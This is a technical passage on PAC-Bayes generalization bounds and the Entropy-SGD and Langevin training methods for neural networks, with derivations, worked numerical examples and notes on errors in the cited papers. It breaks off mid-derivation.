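# Entropy-SGD and PAC-Bayes-SGD: training neural networks with noise to obtain generalization guarantees

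## What the guarantees say and the tools they need

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs agree with labelled examples. The usual algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss on a small random batch of examples. Entropy-SGD, PAC-Bayes-SGD, Entropy-SGLD and Langevin training are variants that add random noise to the weights. Some add it at every step, while others train a probability distribution over weights and draw the finished network from it at random.

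Researchers use such noise for two purposes. It may steer training towards weights that make fewer mistakes on new data, and it lets them compute, from the training set alone, an upper limit on how often the network will be wrong. These purposes are distinct, because a method can lower test error without providing a valid limit, or provide a valid limit that is too loose to be useful.

### The random-label puzzle

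Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples, which by older statistical intuition should make them memorize the training data and perform poorly on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much such networks can memorize. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a data set of small pictures in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard image classifiers with the settings unchanged. An Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, just as it had on the true ones. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, which is chance level, after training on random ones. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Random labels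 made training longer only by a small constant factor.

Regularizers, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting, did not account for the difference. Data augmentation and weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalized without them.

This is a problem for any theory based only on the size of the network. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the classical approach, uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training error and true error for every function in the model class at once. The bound grows with the capacity of the class, meaning its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data. The architecture, the algorithm and the number of images were the same in both of Zhang's runs. A bound that depends only on these and holds for every source of data must allow for the gap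 of about 90 percentage points on the random labels, so it must also allow a gap that large on the true labels.

For a finite set of $M$ candidate functions, the classical bound adds $\sqrt{\ln(M/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the training error, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) applies this bound to a network with 1,000,100 weights, each restricted to −1 or +1, and 10,000 images. With $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is about 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic error), although an error rate cannot exceed 1. A hundred times more images would reduce the term to 0.59, which is still worse than tossing a coin. A bound that is above 1 or no better than guessing is called vacuous.

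Researchers still don't agree on why the networks generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many recent proposals appeal to the simplicity of the particular function that training finds, and that no theorem connects that kind of simplicity to low error on new data. The methods in this report start from a theorem that bounds the error. The bound can differ between true and random labels because it depends on which region of weight space the network reaches when trained on them.

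### Risk, loss and the stochastic network

Let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be the training set, each $z_i$ an input with its label. The standing assumption is that the examples come independently from one unknown distribution, and that new data will come from the same one. Write $w$ for the vector of $d$ weights and $\ell(w, z)$ for the loss of the network with weights $w$ on example $z$. The risk and the empirical risk are

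$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(w,z)], \qquad \hat R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, z_i).$$

Training uses $\hat R$, but the user cares about $R$. The difference $R - \hat R$ is the generalization gap. For a weight vector $w$ chosen before seeing the training data, $\hat R(w)$ is an unbiased estimate of $R(w)$. This is no longer true when the same data are used to choose $w$.

For classification, the natural loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. Gradient descent cannot minimize this loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training uses a smooth surrogate. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and a real-valued output $h$, a common surrogate is the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-hy})/\ln 2$. It equals 1 when $h = 0$ and is never below the 0-1 loss, so a small surrogate risk implies a small error rate. With several classes,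 the usual surrogate is the cross-entropy $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

Neither surrogate is bounded above, but the theorems below require losses between 0 and 1 (or in some other fixed interval). One solution is to train on the surrogate and then evaluate the bound for the 0-1 loss, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) did in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. Another is to modify the surrogate so that it is bounded. Bounds on "the loss" can therefore refer to different losses, so it helps to check which one is meant.

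The guarantees mostly concern a stochastic network: a distribution $Q$ over weight vectors, from which the user draws fresh weights for every prediction. Its risk and empirical risk are averages over the draw,

$$R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[R(w)], \qquad \hat R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat R(w)].$$

This differs from letting many networks vote and from using the single network at the centre of $Q$. A bound on $R(Q)$ does not automatically apply to either.

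### KL divergence: the price of moving the weights

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count of functions $M$ with a measure of how far $Q$ has moved from a distribution $P$ chosen without the training data. $P$ has the name prior and $Q$ the name posterior, although neither has to express anybody's beliefs. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

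where $q$ and $p$ are the two densities. It is zero only when $Q = P$, it is not symmetric, and it is infinite if $Q$ puts probability where $P$ has none. The use of natural logarithms makes its unit the nat.

The definition shows why noise in the weights matters. If the candidates form a finite set, $Q$ can put all its probability on one of them, $w$, and the KL divergence is then $\ln(1/P(w))$ nats. For a uniform prior over $M$ candidates, this is the $\ln M$ of the classical bound. Under a continuous prior such as a Gaussian, any single weight vector has probability zero, so $Q$ has to spread out to keep the divergence finite.

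For two Gaussians in $d$ dimensions, with means $\mu_Q, \mu_P$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_Q, \Sigma_P$, the divergence has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \tfrac12\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q) - d + (\mu_P-\mu_Q)^\top \Sigma_P^{-1}(\mu_P-\mu_Q) + \ln\frac{\det \Sigma_P}{\det\Sigma_Q}\right].$$

If both are round, with standard deviation $s$ for $Q$ and $\sigma$ for $P$ in every direction, this becomes

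$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\|\mu_Q-\mu_P\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac d2\left[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right].$$

The first term grows with the distance between the posterior and prior means, and the second grows as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior. The second is usually larger. Moving the mean by ten prior standard deviations adds 50 nats. Halving the standard deviation adds only 0.318 nats per weight, but that comes to about 150,000 nats in a network of 471,000 weights, and the bounds below divide this number by $n$. With a few tens of thousands of examples, a useful bound needs a posterior that stays nearly as wide as the prior in most directions and still classifies the training data well. This is possible only where the loss stays low over a broad region of weight space.

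### The PAC-Bayes theorem

David McAllester developed the theory in 1999 ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), and John Langford and Matthias Seeger gave it the form that most numerical work uses. It measures the gap between training error and true error by the KL divergence between two coin flips, one landing heads with probability $q$ and the other with probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac qp + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

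Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved the version with the smaller constants. Take a loss in $[0,1]$, at least eight examples, a prior $P$ that does not depend on $S$, and a $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$, for all posteriors $Q$ simultaneously,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

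The only random object in this statement is the training set. If we drew many training sets of size $n$ from the same source, at most a fraction $\delta$ of them would have even one $Q$ that violates the inequality. Since the inequality holds for all $Q$ at once, the user may look at the data, run any algorithm, try a hundred posteriors and keep the best.

The probability $1-\delta$ is over the training set only, since $R(Q)$ is already an average over the draw of the weights. If $R(Q) = 0.1$, some draws can have a much higher error rate, but at most a fifth of them can have one of 0.5 or more. Alquier also gives a version for a single draw, which replaces the KL divergence with $\ln(q(w)/p(w))$ at the drawn weights. The probability in that version is over both the training set and the draw.

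The proof is short and shows why the prior has to be independent of the sample. Fix one $w$. Maurer shows that the average of $\exp[n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))]$ over training sets is at most $2\sqrt n$. Now average over $w \sim P$ as well. Because $P$ is the same for every training set, the two averages can trade places, and Markov's inequality implies that, except with probability $\delta$,

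$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))}\big] \le \frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

The remaining step is to move from an expectation under $P$ to one under $Q$. For any function $f$ of the weights and any $Q$, $\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^f]$. This follows from the Gibbs calculation below. Setting $f = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))$ and using the convexity of $\mathrm{kl}$ completes the argument.

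If $P$ depended on $S$, the exchange of averages would fail and the bound could be badly wrong. Suppose someone trains a network to zero error on 55,000 random binary labels, then sets both $P$ and $Q$ to a point mass on the resulting weights. The KL divergence and the training error are both 0, so with $\delta = 0.025$ the formula gives an error rate of at most 0.02%, although the network's true error rate is 50%.

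The term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ is in a sense an artefact. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound without it for a single predictor fixed in advance, but the direct argument behind that bound does not combine with the PAC-Bayes proof. The term hardly matters in practice, because it is about 6 nats at $n = 55{,}000$, while the KL divergence of a trained network is typically in the thousands.

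A second family of bounds is linear in the empirical risk and the KL divergence, which makes them easier to optimize. Fix $\beta > 0$ before seeing the data. For a loss in $[0,1]$, Alquier proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$,

$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\beta} + \frac{\beta}{8n}.$$

Dziugaite (2018), in the thesis *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning*, uses a version that multiplies where this one adds. In the same notation, and for $\beta < 2n$,

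$$R(Q) \le \frac{1}{1-\beta/(2n)}\left[\hat R(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\beta}\right].$$

The best $\beta$ depends on the data through $\hat R(Q)$ or the KL divergence, so the user cannot simply plug it in afterwards. The user can instead choose a finite grid of values beforehand and divide $\delta$ by the number of grid points, which adds the logarithm of that number to the bound's $\log(1/\delta)$ term. Another option is a linear bound that holds for every $\beta$ at once, which *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) derives from the binary-KL theorem with a small additional logarithmic term.

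### From the theorem to a number

The binary-KL theorem limits $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|R(Q))$, and the user wants a limit on $R(Q)$. Write $c$ for the right-hand side of the theorem. The certificate is the largest true error rate compatible with it:

$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q\,|\,c) = \sup\{p \in [0,1] : \mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) \le c\}, \qquad q = \hat R(Q).$$

No simple formula exists for general $q$, but for $p$ above $q$ the function $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ rises steadily, so a root-finder works. Dziugaite and Roy start from the standard inequality $2(q-p)^2 \le \mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$, which gives the square-root bound

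$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q\,|\,c) \le q + \sqrt{c/2},$$

and improve on it with Newton's method, that is, by repeating

$$p \leftarrow p - \frac{\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) - c}{\frac{1-q}{1-p} - \frac qp}.$$

If the square-root bound is already 1 or more, they return 1.

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with 471,000 weights to sort 55,000 images of handwritten digits into two groups. The stochastic version had an empirical error of 0.028 and a KL divergence of 5,144 nats. With $\delta = 0.025$, Maurer's theorem gives $c = (5144 + 9.8)/55{,}000 \approx 0.0937$, and the square-root bound is $0.028 + 0.216 \approx 0.244$. Starting from that bound, Newton's method gives 0.167 and then converges to 0.161. They reported the same 0.161, using a version of the theorem with slightly larger constants. Since $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ is convex in $p$, the iterates approach the answer from above, so stopping a step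 early still gives a valid but slightly looser bound.

The better calculation thus reduced the bound by a third without changing the network. The linear bounds do no better than the square-root bound here. Even with the ideal $\beta$, the additive bound is 0.244 and the multiplicative bound is 0.240.

The difference grows as training error shrinks. At $q = 0$ the inversion has an exact solution, $1 - e^{-c}$, which is close to $c$ when $c$ is small. For $c = 0.01$, the inversion gives a certificate of about 1%, while the square root gives 7%. The multiplicative linear bound is also small at zero training error, where its best value is about $2c$.

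The square-root bound is still useful for training because it is smooth and easy to differentiate, even where the exact inversion is stuck at 1 and provides no useful gradient. A reasonable practice is to train on a convenient upper bound and report the exact inversion at the end. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) refines the training step by optimizing the smaller of two simple upper bounds, one of them the square root, which keeps the objective close to the exact value over a wider range.

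### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed $\beta$, minimizing either linear bound over $Q$ means minimizing $\hat R(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)/\beta$. This problem has an exact solution, the Gibbs posterior $G_\beta$, which reweights the prior according to training loss:

$$g_\beta(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{-\beta \hat R(w)}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[e^{-\beta\hat R(w)}\big].$$

The idea and the name come from statistical physics, where $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. A hot system (small $\beta$) moves among many states, and as it cools it concentrates on those of low energy. Olivier Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) developed the theory of such posteriors in detail.

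To see that $G_\beta$ is the minimizer, take any $Q$ and write out its divergence from $G_\beta$. Since $\ln g_\beta(w) = \ln p(w) - \beta\hat R(w) - \ln Z_\beta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,G_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \beta\hat R(Q) + \ln Z_\beta.$$

Divide by $\beta$ and rearrange:

$$\hat R(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\beta} = -\frac1\beta\ln Z_\beta + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,G_\beta)}{\beta}.$$

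The first term on the right does not involve $Q$. The second is never negative and vanishes only at $Q = G_\beta$. Therefore

$$\min_Q\left[\hat R(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\beta}\right] = -\frac1\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[e^{-\beta \hat R(w)}\big].$$

Replacing $-\beta\hat R$ with an arbitrary function $f$ in the same lines gives the inequality that the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem borrowed.

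The right-hand side is larger when low-loss weights are rarer under the prior. Local entropy, which Entropy-SGD tries to maximize, is a logarithm of the same kind, with the weighting centred on the current weights. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data and $\beta = n$, then $G_\beta$ is the Bayesian posterior, but the PAC-Bayes theorem does not require the likelihood to be correct.

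As an example, three candidates A, B and C have empirical risks 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50, and each has prior probability one third. The last column gives Alquier's linear bound for $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, assuming the user fixed that row's $\beta$ in advance.

| β | A | B | C | Empirical risk of the Gibbs posterior | KL from the prior (nats) | Minimum of empirical risk + KL/β | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
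| 1 | 0.386 | 0.367 | 0.246 | 0.179 | 0.018 | 0.197 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 0.618 | 0.375 | 0.007 | 0.072 | 0.399 | 0.112 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 1.058 | 0.061 | 0.216 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 1.099 | 0.051 | 1.30 |

At $\beta = 1$ the posterior is still close to the prior. At $\beta = 10$ it puts almost no probability on C but still divides the rest between A and B, whose risks differ by only 0.05. At $\beta = 100$ nearly all the probability is on A, and the KL divergence is close to its maximum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$.

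Unlike the empirical risk, the bound is uselessly large at both ends of the range of $\beta$, because the confidence term $\ln(1/\delta)/\beta$ dominates when $\beta$ is small and $\beta/(8n)$ dominates when it is large. Trying all four values of $\beta$ and keeping the best would require replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(4/\delta)$, which would raise the bound from 0.216 to 0.230.

### Sampling with Langevin dynamics

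With three candidates, $Z_\beta$ is a sum of three terms. With a million weights it is an integral over a million dimensions, and nobody can compute it or draw from $G_\beta$ directly. Langevin dynamics offers an indirect way. It moves the weights downhill while shaking them, with the shaking matched to the temperature. Let

$$U(w) = \hat R(w) - \frac1\beta \ln p(w),$$

so that $e^{-\beta U(w)}$ is proportional to the Gibbs density. In continuous time the weights follow

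$$dw_t = -\nabla U(w_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2/\beta}\;dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the limit of many tiny independent Gaussian kicks. The factor $\sqrt{2/\beta}$ is the thermal noise. If $\rho$ is the density of the weights at time $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\left(\rho\,\nabla U + \frac1\beta\nabla\rho\right).$$

For $\rho \propto e^{-\beta U}$, the gradient $\nabla\rho$ equals $-\beta\rho\,\nabla U$, so the bracket is zero and the density stops changing. Under suitable conditions on $U$, the process approaches this distribution from any starting point, so in the long run it samples the Gibbs posterior.

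A computer has to take finite steps, and on a large data set it cannot afford the full gradient at each one. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) accepts both compromises. With step size $\eta$, a minibatch of $k$ randomly chosen examples and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\sigma$ centred at zero, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[\frac1k\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i) + \frac{w_t}{\beta\sigma^2}\right] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\sqrt{2/\beta}\;\xi_t,$$

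where $\xi_t$ is a fresh vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. Take away the last term and this is SGD with weight decay. The kicks look small: at $\beta = 55{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.01$, each weight receives noise of about 0.0006 per step. Across 471,000 weights, however, the noise vector has a length of about 0.41.

How far the compromises distort the result is easy to work out for one weight with $U(w) = w^2/2$, where the correct distribution has variance $1/\beta$. With exact gradients and finite steps, the variance settles at $1/[\beta(1-\eta/2)]$, which is 5% too large for $\eta = 0.1$. If the minibatch gradient also has an independent error of variance $v$, the long-run variance becomes

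$$\frac{2/\beta + \eta v}{2-\eta}.$$

Both errors go to zero as $\eta$ does, but a smaller $\eta$ requires more steps. At a fixed step size, the minibatch error is the bigger problem because it does not shrink as $\beta$ grows. At a low enough temperature, the thermal noise is negligible compared with the minibatch noise, and the weights behave as if the temperature were higher than its nominal value.

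Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, describe variants that fix part of this. For instance, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm accepts or rejects each proposed step so that the long-run limit is again exactly the Gibbs distribution. The run may still have to be impractically long, because a network's loss surface can have many separate valleys, and a process that starts in one must visit the others in the right proportions.

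This may not matter for training alone, since a poor sample from the Gibbs posterior can still be a good network, but it matters for the certificate. The KL divergence in the theorem is that of the distribution the weights actually came from, so inserting the formula for $G_\beta$ bounds the risk of a distribution that the algorithm only approximates. Maurer and colleagues consider the known convergence guarantees too weak to make such bounds both rigorous and practical on real problems, and their experiments use a heuristic calibration to compensate.

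## Entropy-SGD: training towards wide low-loss regions

A useful PAC-Bayes bound needs a wide region of weight space where the loss stays low. Entropy-SGD moves the weights towards such regions during training. Its inventors designed it to lower test error and speed up training rather than to produce a bound, and it returns a single weight vector with no generalization guarantee.

### Dense clusters of solutions

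The idea comes from statistical physics. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi et al., 2015) studied the perceptron, a single-layer network, with each of its $d$ weights restricted to −1 or +1. The task was to memorize random labels for random inputs. For large $d$, weight settings that get every label right exist as long as there are fewer than about $0.83d$ inputs. According to the standard analysis, nearly all of these solutions are isolated, meaning that a fixed fraction of the weights must flip to reach another solution. A search that changes a few weights at a time should therefore get stuck, yet a few simple algorithms were known to succeed with up to about $0.7d$ inputs.

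Baldassi and colleagues examined the solutions that these algorithms find. A random walk from one of them through neighbouring solutions could travel far, and the number of solutions around the starting point grew exponentially with $d$. The standard analysis misses such clusters because it describes the typical solution, and the clusters make up a vanishing share of the total. To find them analytically, the physicists gave each solution more weight the more solutions it had near it. The logarithm of the number of nearby solutions, divided by $d$, was the first version of local entropy.

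When a second perceptron supplied the labels, so that there was a rule to learn, the clustered solutions also made fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions did. A random search that maximized local entropy solved the memorization task in a time that grew almost linearly with $d$, whereas the time for simulated annealing, a standard search method, grew exponentially.

These results were for discrete weights. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016), from the same line of work, found that they depended only weakly on the number of bits per weight and conjectured that similar reasoning applies to conventional networks. Entropy-SGD attempts to apply that reasoning to training conventional networks.

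### Flat directions in trained networks

For continuous weights, the natural description of a minimum is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If an eigenvalue is near zero, moving the weights a little in the corresponding direction hardly changes the loss.

In *Entropy-SGD* (2016), Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, including Baldassi and his co-author Riccardo Zecchina, computed the full Hessian of a small convolutional network with 47,658 weights. They had trained the network on the MNIST digits to a test error of 2.4%. About 94% of the eigenvalues were smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude. The largest was almost 40, and the most negative was −0.46. Small fully connected and text-generating networks showed the same pattern. The full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 network with 1.6 million weights would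 have taken too much computation, so they used a diagonal approximation, and about 95% of its entries were near zero.

They took this as evidence that minima which generalize well lie in wide valleys. The evidence is fairly weak, because every network they examined came from ordinary training and worked well, so there was no badly generalizing minimum to compare with. A network with more weights than the data can determine should also have many flat directions anyway. The observation does show that flat directions are common enough for an algorithm to use.

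### Local entropy and its gradient

With continuous weights nobody can count neighbours, so Chaudhari and colleagues replaced the count with an integral. In the notation used so far,

$$F_\gamma(w) = \ln \int \exp\left(-\beta \hat R(w') - \frac{\beta\gamma}{2}\|w'-w\|^2\right) dw'.$$

The integral runs over all weight vectors $w'$. A vector contributes more if its loss is lower or if it is closer to $w$. The scope $\gamma$ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. $F_\gamma(w)$ is therefore large when a large volume of low-loss weights lies near $w$. It is low on a broad plateau with high loss, because every contribution to the integral is small.

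The original definition sets $\beta = 1$, on the grounds that $\gamma$ gives similar control. We need the general form here because the algorithm doesn't run at $\beta = 1$.

It helps to turn the score back into a loss by writing $\hat R_\gamma(w) = -F_\gamma(w)/\beta$. Up to a constant,

$$\hat R_\gamma(w) = -\frac1\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{w'\sim \mathcal N(w,\, I/(\beta\gamma))}\big[e^{-\beta\hat R(w')}\big].$$

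This is the minimum that the Gibbs posterior attains when the prior is a Gaussian centred at $w$. Maximizing local entropy thus amounts to choosing the centre of the prior using the training data. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) worked out this link to PAC-Bayes bounds in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*. The smoothed loss $\hat R_\gamma$ approaches the original loss as $\gamma$ grows and the Gaussian shrinks, and it becomes constant as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

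This smoothing differs from averaging the loss over random perturbations. Suppose half of the weight vectors near $w$ have loss 0 and half have loss 1. The average is 0.5. The smoothed loss is $-\ln[(1+e^{-\beta})/2]/\beta$, which is 0.38 at $\beta = 1$ and only 0.007 at $\beta = 100$. So at low temperature, the smoothed loss at a point is low if enough nearby weight vectors have low loss, however high the loss of the others.

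The gradient follows by differentiating under the integral sign. Only the distance term depends on $w$, and its derivative brings down a factor $\beta\gamma(w'-w)$:

$$\nabla F_\gamma(w) = \frac{\int \beta\gamma\,(w'-w)\,e^{-\beta \hat R(w') - \frac{\beta\gamma}{2}\|w'-w\|^2}\,dw'}{\int e^{-\beta \hat R(w') - \frac{\beta\gamma}{2}\|w'-w\|^2}\,dw'} = \beta\gamma\,\big(\langle w'\rangle - w\big).$$

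Here $\langle w'\rangle$ is the mean of the local Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to the exponential in the integral. Gradient ascent on local entropy therefore moves $w$ towards the average of the good weight vectors around it. (Dziugaite and Roy print the difference the other way round, both in the formula and in the outer step of their algorithm. Taken literally, that would drive the weights away from the mean.)

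For example, suppose $w$ is midway between two equally deep valleys, each at distance 1, and one is three times as wide as the other. The ordinary gradient at $w$ may be zero, but the local Gibbs distribution has about three quarters of its mass in the wide valley and one quarter in the narrow one. Its mean is therefore about half a unit from $w$ towards the wide valley, and $w$ moves in that direction.

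The gradient of the smoothed loss can also be written as

$$\nabla \hat R_\gamma(w) = \gamma\,\big(w - \langle w'\rangle\big) = \big\langle \nabla \hat R(w')\big\rangle.$$

The second equality holds because the total derivative of the local Gibbs density integrates to zero. Each step therefore uses the ordinary gradient averaged over nearby low-loss weights.

### The two loops

Nobody can compute $\langle w'\rangle$ exactly for a large network, so Entropy-SGD estimates it with a short run of SGLD. The algorithm is one gradient descent inside another. Each outer step works as follows.

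1. Copy the current weights twice, setting $w' = w$ and $\mu = w$. The copy $w'$ will move, and $\mu$ will record its average position.
2. Draw a minibatch of $k$ examples and compute the direction $g = \frac1k\sum_i \nabla\ell(w', z_i) + \gamma(w'-w)$. The first part is the ordinary gradient at $w'$, and the second pulls $w'$ back towards $w$.
3. Move the copy: $w' \leftarrow w' - \eta' g + \sqrt{\eta'}\,\varepsilon\,\xi$, where $\eta'$ is the inner step size, $\varepsilon$ is the thermal noise and $\xi$ is a vector of standard normal numbers.
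4. Update the average: $\mu \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha w'$.
5. After $L$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, move the real weights: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\gamma(w-\mu)$.

Steps 2 and 3 are the SGLD update from the previous section with the prior centred at $w$ instead of zero. In practice, Chaudhari and colleagues dropped the factor $\gamma$ from step 5 because it interfered with the usual schedule of shrinking the learning rate $\eta$. The outer step then replaces $w$ with $\mu$ when there is no momentum and $\eta = 1$, the value they started from in most runs.

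The experiments used 5 to 20 inner steps, an inner step size between 0.1 and 1, an averaging constant of 0.75, and thermal noise between 0.0001 and 0.001. Shrinking the inner step size during training made results worse. It is unclear whether the 0.75 weight belongs on the newest position or the old average. The update printed in the 2016 paper, shown in step 4, puts it on the newest position. Two follow-up papers put 0.75 on the old average and 0.25 on the newest position, and one of them describes this as equivalent to the original implementation. Under either version, $\mu$ mostly reflects the last few positions of $w'$.

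Scoping increases the scope during training, setting it to $\gamma_t = \gamma_0(1+\gamma_1)^t$ at outer step $t$. The small initial scope smooths the loss heavily, and larger values later restore finer detail. On CIFAR-10 the scope started at 0.03 and grew by a factor of 1.001 per step, doubling about every 693 steps, whereas the text model for Penn Treebank used a fixed scope of 0.001.

With these settings, the inner loop stops long before it reaches the local Gibbs distribution. In a flat direction, only the pull towards $w$ confines the copy $w'$, so it needs roughly $1/(\eta'\gamma)$ steps to settle into that distribution. With an inner step size of 0.1, that is about 330 steps at the initial scope used on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 at the initial scope of 0.0001 used on MNIST, but the algorithm takes only 20. At the start of training, the number of inner steps therefore limits how far $w'$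 moves, and the scope has almost no effect.

Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*, therefore call the estimate of $\langle w'\rangle$ "rather biased". They also point out that without thermal noise, the inner loop approximately solves an ordinary minimization problem near $w$. Without noise, pull or averaging, they note, Entropy-SGD becomes Lookahead, an optimizer that takes a few ordinary steps and then moves the weights from their starting point part of the way to where those steps ended.

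Entropy-SGD computes $L$ gradients for every change in $w$ and stores extra copies of the weights. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Bruno, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) puts its memory use at double that of plain SGD.

### A valley with known curvature

A quadratic valley is the one case where the integral has a simple answer, and it shows what local entropy does to the loss. Take a single direction with $\hat R(w) = \frac a2 w^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. Completing the square in the exponent gives

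$$\frac a2 w'^2 + \frac\gamma2 (w'-w)^2 = \frac{a+\gamma}{2}\left(w' - \frac{\gamma w}{a+\gamma}\right)^2 + \frac12\,\frac{a\gamma}{a+\gamma}\,w^2.$$

The local Gibbs distribution is therefore a Gaussian with mean $\gamma w/(a+\gamma)$ and variance $1/[\beta(a+\gamma)]$. Integrating over $w'$ and taking the logarithm yields

$$\hat R_\gamma(w) = \frac12\,\frac{a\gamma}{a+\gamma}\,w^2 + \frac{\ln(a+\gamma)}{2\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

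The curvature has dropped from $a$ to $a\gamma/(a+\gamma)$, which is always below $\gamma$. The floor of the valley has also risen by $\ln(a+\gamma)/(2\beta)$, which is larger for a narrow valley than for a wide one. This width term is the only reason to prefer the wider of two equally deep valleys, because the first term is zero at the bottom of both. With several directions, the width terms add up.

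| Scope γ | Smoothed curvature for a = 100 | For a = 1 | For a = 0.01 | Extra height of the floor at a = 100 over a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.0075 | 2.29/β |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 1.96/β |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.34/β |

At a small scope, valleys whose curvatures differ by a factor of 100 have nearly the same gentle slope. As the scope grows, the valleys regain their original shapes and the preference for wide ones fades.

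*Deep Relaxation* (Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues, 2017) works through the same example with $1/\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$. Its printed formula omits a curvature-dependent term, and without that term the narrow valley would appear to have the lower minimum.

### What the thermal noise setting does

The reduction in curvature does not depend on $\beta$, but the width term is inversely proportional to it. The thermal noise $\varepsilon$ in step 3 equals $\sqrt{2/\beta}$, so $\beta = 2/\varepsilon^2$. This gives $\beta = 2$ million for MNIST, where $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and $\beta = 200$ million for CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, where $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

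At $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 200$ million, the difference of $1.96/\beta$ between curvatures 100 and 1 is about 0.00000001. If two valleys differ this way in a single direction, the objective favors the narrow one whenever it is deeper by more than that amount, so width can matter only when summed over many directions. If all 1.6 million directions of the CIFAR-10 network differed this much, the wide valley would have an advantage equivalent to 0.016 in cross-entropy. But the measured spectra had only a few directions with large curvature, and if 1% of the directions differed, the advantage would be 0.00016. Width can matter more in the MNIST setting, where the same sum over all directions is 0.13 for a network with 131,220 weights.

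In the limit of zero noise the preference for width disappears entirely. The smoothed loss becomes

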